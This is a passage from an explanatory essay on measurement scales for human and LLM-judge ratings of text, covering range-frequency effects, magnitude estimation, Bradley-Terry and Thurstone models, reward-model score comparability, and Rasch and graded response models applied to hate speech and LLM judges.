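A rating also depends on what else people are rating. Allen Parducci explained this in the 1960s as a compromise between two habits. People spread the categories evenly over the range of stimuli they see, and they also try to use each category about equally often. On a scale from 1 to 7, his range-frequency theory predicts a rating of

1 + 6 × [wR + (1 − w)F]

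R is the stimulus's position in the range, (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where s is its true level. F is its position in the ranking, (rank − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of stimuli and the lowest has rank 1. The weight w is often close to one half.

Suppose that rudeness has amounts and that "You could have looked that up yourself" has a rudeness of 3, on a scale where 10 is vicious abuse. Raters see it along with four other replies, and w is 0.5:

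| Rudeness of the other four replies | R | F | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 4 (mostly polite) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5.50 |
| 2, 8, 9, 10 (mostly abusive) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.13 |
| 0, 1, 2, 10 (one abusive) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 4.15 |
| 0, 8, 9, 10 (one polite) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 2.65 |

The same reply gets a 5.5 among polite replies and about a 2 among abusive ones. In the last two rows, the range is the same, and the rating changes only because the other replies cluster at different ends of it.

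If people responded only to the range, a new batch would change the zero and the unit of the ratings but leave the intervals equal. Responding to rank makes the intervals unequal. In the third batch, the replies with rudeness 2, 3 and 10 get ratings of 3.10, 4.15 and 7. The step from 3 to 10 is seven times as large as the step from 2 to 3, but the difference in ratings is only 2.7 times as large. Responding to rank may also explain part of the curvature that Stevens and Galanter found. If loudness follows Stevens's law, sounds that are evenly spaced in decibels are closer together in loudness at the quiet end, and responding to rank spreads out their ratings.

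For a developer, the risk is greatest when people rate an old model's outputs in one batch and a new model's in another. Both averages may fall near the middle of the scale even if the new model is much less toxic. Mixing the outputs in one batch makes the two averages comparable, but the size of the gap still depends on the mixture. Switching to magnitude estimation wouldn't remove the problem. In one set of experiments, estimates of different parts of a range followed inconsistent power laws, and the part people judged first affected their later estimates.

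### Sentences have no decibels

Psychophysicists can plot their judgments against a physical intensity, but a text has no physical amount of rudeness or helpfulness. Keller faced this problem with acceptability, which is how natural a sentence sounds to a native speaker, and tried to replace physical intensity with the number of rules of word order that a sentence breaks. He had 34 German speakers give magnitude estimates for sentences that broke between zero and five such rules. The best-fitting power law was

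acceptability = 2.21 − 1.21 × S^0.36

where S is the number of violations. The first violation lowers acceptability by 1.21 and the second by only another 0.34. The curve fitted better than a straight line, with an adjusted correlation of 0.78 against 0.67.

Unlike decibels, violations aren't equal units. Keller's fit improved to 0.85 when he gave each rule its own weight, and a misplaced verb then counted 4.5 times as much as a misplaced pronoun. But he estimated those weights from the same judgments the law was supposed to explain. The curve may also reflect how people use numbers rather than how acceptability falls. Counting the slurs in a toxic comment would raise the same difficulties.

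### Magnitude estimation of acceptability

Linguists took up magnitude estimation after Bard, Robertson and Sorace recommended it in 1996, hoping it would capture finer distinctions than a 7-point scale and measure the distances between sentences. In a typical experiment, people give a number to a reference sentence and then judge every other sentence in proportion to it. Researchers usually analyse the logarithms of these numbers. This treats equal ratios as equal differences, so the resulting scale is spaced differently from the one people reported.

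Judging ratios requires a zero, and it isn't clear what a sentence with zero acceptability would be. The conference abstract *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments* reviews about 20 experiments and suggests that each participant makes up their own zero. When the reference sentence changed, results from one experiment no longer predicted the values in another. In 2011 the linguist Jon Sprouse found that commutativity does not hold for acceptability judgments, so people's ratio judgments of sentences lack even the consistency that most people show with loudness.

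Magnitude estimates aren't more informative in practice either. Weskott and Fanselow had two groups judge German sentences twice, two weeks apart. Both groups called each sentence acceptable or unacceptable in one session. In the other, one group rated the sentences from 1 to 7 and the second gave magnitude estimates. In the first experiment, word order explained between 95% and 98% of the variance in the average judgments with every method, so averaged yes-or-no answers separated the two word orders as well as magnitude estimates did.

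Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, ran a broader comparison with 300 English sentences and about 130 people in each of four groups. Some people rated sentences on a row of five buttons, while others gave magnitude estimates relative to a reference sentence fixed at 100. Participants also chose the better of two sentences. The researchers used choices between randomly paired sentences to calculate latent scores with Louis Thurstone's model, which infers the distance between two stimuli from how often people confuse them. All the methods gave similar results when repeated, but magnitude estimates were among the least reliable, mainly because people used the numbers in different ways. Of 150 sentence pairs that linguists had judged to differ, 24 showed no significant difference with the five buttons, compared with 35 or 44 with magnitude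 estimates, depending on the analysis.

The five-button ratings and Thurstone's scores correlated at about 0.95. Langsford and colleagues conclude that concerns about unknown distances between the response options need not limit how researchers interpret the ratings. The agreement is some evidence for this, since the two methods make different assumptions. But a correlation coefficient is a poor test of equal intervals. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their correlation with their own squares is 0.97, even though squaring makes equal intervals very unequal. Magnitude estimates also agreed well with the ratings, but only after the researchers took the logarithms of the estimates. Ratings that are linear in those logarithms follow a curve when plotted against the estimates themselves, as Stevens and Galanter found for loudness.

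### RankME and sliders

Researchers have also used magnitude estimation on computer-generated text. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, describe a 2012 study in which people judged the connectives in generated sentences against a reference item. Novikova and colleagues (2018), in *RankME*, combined magnitude estimation with ranking by having people judge the outputs of several systems relative to one another. They compared this method with 6-point ratings and ordinary magnitude estimation on 100 outputs from each of three systems, with three crowdworkers per output. The table shows the workers' agreement when they judged each attribute in a separate task, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none.

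| Attribute | 6-point rating | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME did best on all three attributes when workers judged them one at a time. When workers judged all three in the same task, their agreement on quality with RankME fell to 0.10, and 6-point ratings did best on informativeness, at 0.93. Asking about one attribute at a time mattered at least as much as the response format.

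These figures measure reliability, not whether the intervals are equal. Novikova and colleagues also ran the RankME judgments through TrueSkill, a ranking algorithm, keeping only which output won, lost or tied. The order of the systems stayed the same on all three attributes, so the sizes of the numbers made no difference to the ranking. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used RankME on a larger scale, with crowdworkers comparing 20 systems and a baseline, five outputs at a time. Its stated reasons for choosing the method include more consistent ratings and a focus on relative ranking, but not equal intervals.

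In 2013, Yvette Graham and colleagues introduced a continuous slider for machine translation, which raters move between 0 and 100 to show how good a translation is. The researchers remove careless raters by checking whether each one gives lower scores to deliberately damaged translations. They then standardise each rater's scores to correct for raters who are generally lenient or use only part of the slider. Neither step can fix a scale on which equal distances represent unequal differences in quality. A slider lets people make finer distinctions than five buttons do, but Junge and Reisenzein's disgust ratings show that its intervals can still be uneven.

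Translation researchers have since moved towards counting errors. In one widely used scheme, annotators mark each error as minor or major, and a major error counts as much as five minor ones. The unit is explicit, but the researchers chose the five-to-one ratio rather than measuring it. In 2024 Tom Kocmi and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which annotators mark the errors and then set a score from 0 to 100. They found it faster and cheaper than the full error scheme and about as good at ranking systems, but ranking again requires only that the order be right.

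Birnbaum's test would be an easy way to check magnitude estimates of toxicity, because it doesn't require a physical measure of intensity. Raters could compare all 66 pairs of twelve outputs, judging how many times as toxic one output is as the other and, in a separate session, how large the difference between them is. If the pairs fall in the same order on both questions, "twice as toxic" should not be read as a ratio.

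## Deriving intervals from pairwise comparisons

Judges can say which of two texts is more toxic without assigning numbers. Their answers still contain information about how far apart the texts are, because people disagree more often about texts that are similarly toxic. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) showed how to turn this disagreement into a scale.

### From choice rates to distances

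In Thurstone's model, a text doesn't seem equally toxic every time someone reads it. Its apparent toxicity varies around an average, following a normal distribution. A judge comparing texts A and B picks whichever seems more toxic at that moment. Call the averages a and b and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the two variations are independent, the difference between the impressions is also normal, with mean a − b, so

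P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In the simplest version every text has the same standard deviation σ, and the distance between two texts is 1.41 × σ × z. If judges choose A 70% of the time, z is 0.52 and A lies 0.74σ above B.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo first proposed in the 1920s to rate chess players, starts from odds. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, collect more than twenty ways to derive it. One of the simplest is to require that odds multiply, so that the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the log odds must then be a difference between two scores:

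ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = a − b

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A choice rate of 70% puts A 0.85 logits above B.

Both models predict the results of comparisons nobody has made yet. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating C are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of 84.5%. In Thurstone's model with equal noise, the two z values of 0.524 add to 1.049, which gives 85.3%. Comparing A with C therefore tests additivity, the requirement that the distance from A to C equals the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

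| How often A beats C | What follows |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | The choices form a cycle, and no scores can put the texts in order |
| 50% to 70% | The texts have an order, but choices can't depend only on the difference between two scores |
| More than 70%, but far from 85% | Distances may add up, but with a different curve linking distance to choice rate |
| About 85% | Both models fit |

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement that A beat C at least 70% of the time "strong stochastic transitivity" and cites recent work questioning whether real data always satisfy it.

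The test becomes stricter with more texts. If every text is equally noisy, a higher choice rate means a larger gap, so choice rates rank the gaps without anyone judging a gap directly. Enough ranked gaps, however they were obtained, determine the scores except for the zero and the unit. Choice rates also determine, at least in principle, the curve relating gap size to choice rate. Thurstone argued that only one shape of noise could make all the spacings agree, and he regarded finding it as perhaps the most fundamental discovery possible in psychological measurement.

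### Two curves that differ at the extremes

Finding the right curve takes a lot of data. To tell 84.5% from 85.3% with 80% power, researchers would need more than 15,000 comparisons of A with C, even if they already knew the two 70% rates exactly. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. But they space extreme texts differently:

| How often one text beats the other | Distance in Bradley-Terry (70% = 1) | Distance in Thurstone's model (70% = 1) |
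|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | 5.9 |

Comparing very different texts should make it easier to tell the Bradley-Terry model from Thurstone's, but careless answers obscure the difference. If each text in a chain of six beats the next 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that the last text will beat the first about 14 times in 1,000, while Thurstone's model predicts about 4. If judges pick at random 2% of the time, Thurstone's figure also rises to about 14.

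A text that wins every comparison gets an infinite score in either model. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a prior distribution, which partly determines the text's score. The scores of the most toxic outputs, which often matter most to a developer, therefore depend most on modelling choices.

### The unit is the noise in the judgments

Both models express distances in multiples of the noise in people's judgments, not in a unit of toxicity, so the distances grow when judges are more consistent. Suppose a second group of judges perceives the same toxicity in each text but is half as noisy. Under Bradley-Terry, they judge A more toxic than B 84.5% of the time instead of 70%, and the distance between the two texts grows from 0.85 to 1.69 logits.

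With an LLM judge, a developer can produce the same effect by changing the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a judge's choice probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model, applying a temperature T divides every distance by T. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 70% choice probability into 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5% and doubles every distance.

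This stretching is harmless within one study because an interval scale's unit is arbitrary, but a gap of one logit in one study may not equal a gap of one logit in another. The zero is also arbitrary, so comparisons alone can't show whether either text is toxic enough to remove. As in the Rasch paradox, the information about distance comes from inconsistency. A judge who always made the same choice for each pair would provide no distances, because every choice rate would be 0% or 100%.

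A more serious problem arises if some texts are harder to judge consistently than others. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, describes three handwriting samples, each harder to judge than the one before. Judges choose the second over the first 71% of the time and the third over the second just as often, but the second gap is one and a half times as large as the first. Equal choice rates mean equal distances only if the samples are equally hard to judge, and Thurstone doubted that this would hold for English compositions. It seems just as doubtful for toxicity, since readers are likely to disagree more about sarcasm or a veiled threat than about a slur. His fuller model can estimate how much judgments of each text vary, but it needs at least four texts and reliable choice rates for all the pairs.

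The noise in raters' judgments could also grow in proportion to toxicity, as it does with loudness when Weber's law holds. Suppose three texts have toxicities of 1, 2 and 4. Raters would then judge the second more toxic than the first exactly as often as they judge the third more toxic than the second. An analyst who assumes constant noise would space the three texts equally, and the model could fit the comparisons perfectly even though the second gap is twice the first.

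The Bradley-Terry formula itself leaves room for both spacings. With strengths u = e^a and v = e^b, it becomes

P(A beats B) = u / (u + v)

In the 70% example, C, B and A have strengths of 1, 2.33 and 5.44, so the steps between them are 1.33 and 3.11, while the steps between their logarithms are both 0.85. Both sets of numbers predict the same choices. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's remark in 1952 that the logarithms "occur on a linear scale". This is true of the log odds of being chosen, but whether it is true of toxicity depends on whether equally confusable pairs are equally far apart in toxicity. Fechner made the same assumption about just noticeable differences, and von Kries rejected it.

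### Best-worst scaling

One hundred texts make 4,950 pairs, so comparing them all is slow. In best-worst scaling, judges usually see four texts at a time and pick the ones with the most and the least of the attribute. If a judge sees texts W, X, Y and Z and picks W as the most toxic and Z as the least, those two choices give the order of every pair except X and Y, which is five of the six pairs.

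A common score is the number of times judges pick a text as the most toxic, minus the number of times they pick it as the least toxic, divided by the number of times it appears. This score runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't preserve equal distances. Suppose four texts are spaced one logit apart and always appear together, and the chance of each pair of choices is proportional to e^(m − l), where m and l are the logit values of the texts picked as most and least toxic. The texts then get scores of −0.67, −0.16, 0.16 and 0.67, so the outer gaps are about one and a half times as large as the middle one. Like a rating, a text's score also depends on which other texts appear with it.

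Analysts can instead fit the Plackett-Luce choice model, described by Fang and colleagues, which extends Bradley-Terry to sets of more than two texts. Using larger sets means asking judges fewer questions, but it requires another assumption about how people choose, namely that adding other texts never changes the relative odds of choosing one text over another. Suppose judges are evenly split between an insult and a threat. Under this assumption, adding a near-copy of the insult would cut the threat's share to a third. More likely, the two insults would split their half of the votes and the threat would keep most of its own.

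### Why reward scores may not be comparable across prompts

A reward model is a model that scores answers, and developers use its scores as a target when they train a language model. Its training data are usually choices between two answers to the same prompt. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model says that

ln[P(y beats y′) / P(y′ beats y)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

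Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them. If two answers to a medical question have rewards of 2 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt have rewards of 6 and 5, we can subtract 6 from both poems' rewards and still fit people's choices equally well. But both medical answers then have higher rewards than both poems.

Fang and colleagues explain that comparisons can place items on one scale only if they connect all the items, directly or through other items. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that standard preference datasets lack such connections between prompts. A reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so training still settles on some constant that is added to the scores for each prompt. But we can't use the human choices to check whether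 those constants are right.

If two language models answer the same prompts, subtracting one model's reward from the other's cancels each prompt's constant, so the average difference doesn't depend on the constants. A rule that keeps every answer with a reward above 3 does depend on them, and so does a comparison of models that answered different prompts. Even the average difference assumes that rewards have the same unit across prompts. If people judge poems less consistently than medical answers, equally large differences in quality produce smaller differences in reward for the poems, which then count for less in the average.

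One remedy is to connect the prompts through shared reference points. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) measured how boldly 8,485 machine learning papers present their findings. For each paper, an LLM wrote 30 abstracts from the paper's methods and results, each in the style of a different persona, such as a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student". An LLM judge then compared the original abstract with all 30. The personas already had Bradley-Terry scores from 8,700 comparisons with one another, so the judge's comparisons placed every paper on the same scale.

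The link holds only if a persona's boldness doesn't vary with the paper's topic. When Qiu and colleagues recalculated the scores using two separate halves of the panel, the two rankings of the papers had an average correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on the choice of personas, but a rank correlation can't show whether the distances are also stable.

### Cycles in the choices of LLM judges

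The Bradley-Terry model returns scores even when a judge's choices form a cycle. If text A beats text B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the model gives all three texts the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. An analyst who looks only at the scores would conclude that the texts are tied, so it's worth comparing the predicted choice rates with the observed ones.

Qian and colleagues looked for such cycles in eight open-weight LLM judges with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. The judges compared summaries of news articles and replies in conversations, and the researchers counted the share of all groups of three that formed a cycle. Random guessing would produce cycles in 25% of groups. When the judges compared how engaging replies were, the rate averaged 44% across judges.

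The 44% figure probably overstates the problem. Each conversation had six replies, so with a single verdict per pair, at most 8 of the 20 groups of three (40%) can be cyclic. The rate can be higher only if a pair can count in both directions, for example because the judge's choice changes with the order of the two replies. The figure therefore seems to mix real cycles with position bias. Judges this small are also well behind the best current models, which may be more consistent.

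Qian and colleagues fitted a version of Bradley-Terry in which each judge has its own noise level, and found that judges with less noise had fewer cycles (a correlation of at least 0.90 on both datasets). Repeating the comparisons, as one would with human judges, reveals little because an LLM judge's probabilities barely change when it gets the same prompt again. A researcher would have to vary the prompt's wording or the order of the texts.

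The same study gives a reason to distrust the distances implied by these judges' probabilities. A judge might give a 55% chance that one summary is better than another and a 95% chance for a different pair. The study fitted the model once with these probabilities and once with only the winner of each pair. For six of the eight judges, discarding the probabilities brought the ranking of summaries closer to the human ranking. When all eight judges were pooled, keeping the probabilities worked better. Allowing each judge its own noise level helped a little more, raising the average correlation with human rankings from 0.494 to 0.505. But Qian and colleagues warn that a bias shared by most judges, such as a preference for longer answers, can persist in the combined scores.

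### Four ways to score political texts

Licht and colleagues compared pairwise scoring with its alternatives on three collections of political texts. Human judges had already compared many pairs in each collection:

| Texts | Attribute | Number of texts | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers about immigration | Fear or worry about immigration | 334 | 6,489 |
| Campaign ads from the 2008 US Senate elections | Negativity towards the candidates mentioned | 935 | 9,489 |
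| Statements in US House committee hearings | Grandstanding rather than seeking information | 3,499 | 38,348 |

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the human choices and used its scores as the reference. They then tested how well five Llama and Qwen models could reproduce these scores for 100 texts from each collection.

The simplest method was pointwise rating, in which a model rates each text from 1 to 9. The ratings tended to cluster on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the ads either a 1 or an 8. These numbers also varied between models, so the models' distributions differed from one another and from the reference.

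Probability-weighted scoring reduces heaping by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability a model assigns to each. If a model gives 6 a probability of 50%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 20%, its most likely rating is 6 but its weighted mean is 6.7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied general-purpose judging and found that the mean picked the better answer more often than the most likely rating did in 92 of 120 cases. One reason is that the most likely ratings often tie. GPT-4o's most likely rating was the same for both answers in 17% of comparisons on one benchmark, and the means identified the better answer in 72% of those. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating usually concentrated the probabilities on fewer ratings, which made the mean less useful.

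Weighting doesn't always make scores much finer. Llama-3.3-70B put so much probability on a single rating for each ad that the weighted scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, still bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1. The weighted mean also treats the ratings from 1 to 9 as equally spaced, so even finer scores wouldn't show that the intervals are equal.

For pairwise scoring, the LLMs chose between two texts, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the choices into scores. Licht and colleagues changed the order and labels of the texts and averaged the results to cancel position bias. They also fine-tuned smaller models on the human comparisons, with the objective used to train reward models. The table compares Qwen-2.5-72B, with five examples in its prompt, to the much smaller DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on all available training pairs. Distance error is the root mean squared difference from the reference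 scores, so lower is better.

| | Pairwise (Qwen) | Weighted pointwise (Qwen) | Fine-tuned (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation: fear | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Rank correlation: ads | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Rank correlation: grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Distance error: fear | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Distance error: ads | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Distance error: grandstanding | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

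Fine-tuning ordered the texts best on fear and grandstanding, while weighted pointwise scoring was marginally better on the ads. With 2,000 training pairs, the fine-tuned model already reached rank correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73. Without fine-tuning, weighted pointwise scores ordered the texts better than pairwise scores in all three collections, but pairwise scores had the smaller distance error in two.

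Changing a prompt can improve the order of a model's ratings while making the distances between them less accurate, so a researcher who checks only the rank correlation may choose the prompt with the worse distances. When Qwen-2.5-72B rated grandstanding, adding the five examples to the prompt raised the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.66 but also raised the distance error from 0.21 to 0.29.

The distance errors are also limited because the reference scores come from a Bradley-Terry model. A small error shows that a method's intervals match the model's, but equal intervals in the model may not correspond to equal differences in fear or negativity. The pairwise and fine-tuned methods also use the Bradley-Terry curve, which may give them an advantage over pointwise ratings. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if one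 replaces the reference scores with the corresponding strengths.

Even the reference's ordering of texts was sometimes doubtful. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of survey answers on which the reference and Qwen's weighted ratings strongly disagreed. Four people, two of them authors, judged the pairs without knowing which text each method had scored higher. A majority agreed on a winner in 42 pairs, and in 41 of those their choice matched Qwen's.

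Checking the distances requires evidence that doesn't depend on the choice curve, such as Westermann's equal-spacing test. If two gaps on the reference scale were equal but people consistently judged the one higher up the scale to be the larger difference in fear, equal steps in logits would not be equal steps in fear, however well the model predicted their choices.

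## Deriving intervals from graded ratings with item response models

Many datasets of scored texts contain ratings, not comparisons between texts. Item response models turn ratings into latent scores by treating each answer as a contest between a text and a question. The simplest is the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. For a yes-or-no question such as "Is this comment insulting?", it is

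ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = θ − δ

where θ is the comment's latent score and δ is the question's difficulty. A question is difficult if a comment needs a high score before readers answer yes. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the second text.

### Adding raters and rating categories

Raters differ in severity, and many questions have more than two answers. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre developed in the late 1980s, allows for both. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, use this version to measure hate speech:

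ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

P(k) is the probability that a rater chooses category k, and α is the rater's severity. τₖ is the response threshold between categories k − 1 and k, measured relative to the question's difficulty and the rater's severity.

Suppose raters answer a question about how insulting a comment is, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (extremely). The question has a difficulty of −0.5 and thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. If the comment has a score of 1 and the rater a severity of 0.5, then θ − δ − α = 1. Subtracting each threshold from this gives log odds of 2.5 for category 1 over 0, 1 for category 2 over 1, and −0.5 for category 3 over 2. The odds are therefore 12.2, 2.7 and 0.61, so the four probabilities are in the proportions 1 : 12.2 : 33.1 : 20.1. Dividing each by their total gives the middle row of this table. The other rows are for comments one logit lower and one logit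 higher.

| Comment's score | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Odds of 2 over 1 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% | 2.72 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5% | 36% | 59% | 7.39 | 2.54 |

Each additional logit in the comment's score multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighbouring categories by e (about 2.72). The intervals are equal in the sense that this factor is the same for every pair of neighbouring categories, every question and every rater, anywhere on the scale. The average rating doesn't have equal intervals in this sense, because it rises by 0.59 in the first step and by only 0.45 in the second. One logit of rater severity offsets one logit in the comment's score, so if the rater were one logit more severe, the comment with a score of 1 would get the probabilities in the first row.

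When the same raters answer the same questions about every text, the Rasch model ranks the texts in the same order as their total ratings, because the total is the only information it uses from each text's answers. The model changes only the spacing between texts, much as equal steps in probability are unequal in logits. If different raters see different texts, the model can also change the order, because it corrects for differences in the raters' severity.

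### Questions that discriminate differently

In the Rasch model, all questions respond equally sharply to a change in the text's score. The graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, drops this restriction:

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Here bₖ is the score at which a rating of k or higher has a probability of 50%, and a is the question's discrimination. Raising the score by one logit multiplies the odds of such a rating by 2.7 if a is 1, but by 7.4 if a is 2. Suppose two yes-or-no questions have these discriminations and b is 0 for both. A comment with a score of −1 gets a yes 27% of the time on the first question and 12% on the second. For a comment with a score of 1, the figures are 73% and 88%. The second question is less likely to get a yes for the lower-scoring comment but more likely to for the higher-scoring one, so the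 questions have no single order of difficulty.

Kennedy and colleagues rejected such models because they wanted a scale that doesn't depend on which questions or comments happen to be in the study. Some advocates of the Rasch model conclude that no other item response model can give an interval scale. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, replies that measurement theorists have proved that equal intervals are also possible when a third factor, such as discrimination, multiplies the difference between the other two.

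The Rasch model has a weakness of its own when analysts merge rating categories. If we merge categories 2 and 3 in the example above, raising the score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of the merged category over category 1 by 3.6, and raising it from 1 to 2 multiplies them by 4.5. The factor is no longer constant, so the Rasch model cannot hold for both the original four categories and the merged three. The graded response model doesn't have this problem, because merging two categories only removes one value of b.

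### Ten questions about hate speech

Kennedy and colleagues wanted a scale that runs from calls for genocide, through neutral comments, to supportive ones. They collected comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in 2019. Hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so they used preliminary models to select about 50,000 comments with many at both ends of the range. (The Measuring Hate Speech dataset contains most of them.) They recruited 11,143 American crowdworkers, each of whom rated 26 comments. If a comment was about a social group, such as a religion or a nationality, the worker answered ten questions about it:

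| Question | Estimated difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|
| Is the sentiment negative? | −2.62 |
| Is the comment disrespectful towards the group? | −2.26 |
| Does it attack the group or defend it? | −1.10 |
| Does it insult the group? | −0.94 |
| Does it call the group inferior? | −0.51 |
| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.61 |
| Does it humiliate the group? | 0.63 |
| Is it hate speech? (yes, no or unclear) | 0.86 |
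| Does it call for violence against the group? | 2.22 |
| Does it call for killing many of the group's members? | 3.11 |

The difficulties fell in a plausible order that matched the researchers' expectations. Separating a worker's severity from the hatefulness of the comments they saw requires overlapping ratings, so each batch included six comments from a shared reference set, and each of the other comments went to four workers.

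Nine of the ten questions originally had five answer options, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The workers didn't distinguish these options consistently, so Kennedy and colleagues merged some of them to improve the model's fit. This lowered the maximum total score from 36 for those nine questions alone to 32 for all ten.

The researchers also excluded workers who identified a social group in fewer than 20% of their comments, because at least 23% of the comments in each batch were about one. They then used a fit statistic, which equals 1 when a worker's answers are as random as the model predicts, and excluded workers above 1.9 or below 0.37. After further checks, for example on location and completion time, 7,619 workers remained, 32% fewer than at the start. The model then fitted reasonably well. The fit statistics for the ten questions were between 0.85 and 1.19,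 within the usual target of 0.7 to 1.3, and the scores had a reliability of 0.94.

These adjustments make the good fit weaker evidence for the model, as when exam developers discard badly fitting questions. Kennedy and colleagues had independent reasons to exclude many of the workers, such as carelessness. But they also excluded workers whose answers contained too little randomness. Such a worker may have clicked the same option every time, or may have had unusually clear standards.

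The tenth question lets us compare the score with a simple yes-or-no label. The share of workers who called a comment hate speech correlated at 0.60 with its score and so explained 36% of the variance. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the score contains about three times as much information as the share. A share based on four workers is noisy, and it can't distinguish a neutral comment from a supportive one if nobody calls either hate speech, or an insult from a call for genocide if everybody calls both hate speech. Using the answers to all ten questions makes these distinctions possible, but a plain total of those answers could make them too. The comparison therefore supports asking more questions rather than using the Rasch model in particular.

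### Treating versions of a prompt as questions

Item response models can also describe an LLM judge. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges four versions of each rating prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They treated each version as a question in a graded response model, which they chose over a Rasch model because they expected some versions to discriminate better than others. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated summaries, chatbot replies and images. These judges are no longer among the best models.

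Choi and colleagues call a judge consistent if the spread of latent scores behind each rating varies by at most about 10% between versions of the prompt. They call it reliable if at least 70% of the variance in the latent scores reflects differences between texts rather than estimation error. No judge met both standards for every attribute, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash met both for helpfulness. The reliability figures may be too high, because the item response model treats a judge's four ratings of a text as independent evidence. A judge that overrates long answers will probably do so with all four versions of the prompt, and the agreement between its ratings will make the latent scores seem more precise than they are.

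When the versions agree, the ratings also contain little information about distances. To fix the zero and the unit, Choi and colleagues assume that the latent scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a judge gives every text the same rating with all four versions, and 80% of the texts get a 3, 15% a 4 and 5% a 5. The ratings then only sort the texts into three groups, so the gaps between the groups come from the mix of texts and the assumed curve. If the groups fill a normal curve from left to right, their average positions are −0.35, 1.18 and 2.06, and the first gap is 1.7 times the second. In a dataset with the shares reversed, the second gap would be 1.7 times the first. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about item response models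 of AI abilities, whose parameters depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks researchers include.

The normal assumption also complicates comparisons between LLM judges and people. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the typical latent scores of the texts with the highest and lowest ratings. For helpfulness, this distance was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large for the LLM judges as for humans, and they conclude that the judges perceive a wider range of quality. Suppose, however, that a person and an LLM judge rank all the texts identically, but the person gives the highest rating to the best 20% and the lowest to the worst 20%, while the judge gives these ratings to only 2% at each end. The median text in the person's top group is then at the 90th percentile, or 1.28 on a standard normal scale, and the judge's is at the 99th, or 2.33. The bottom groups are symmetric, so the distance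 is 1.8 times as large for the judge. A ratio above 1 may therefore mean only that the judge gives extreme ratings less often.

### Whether an additive model makes the scale interval

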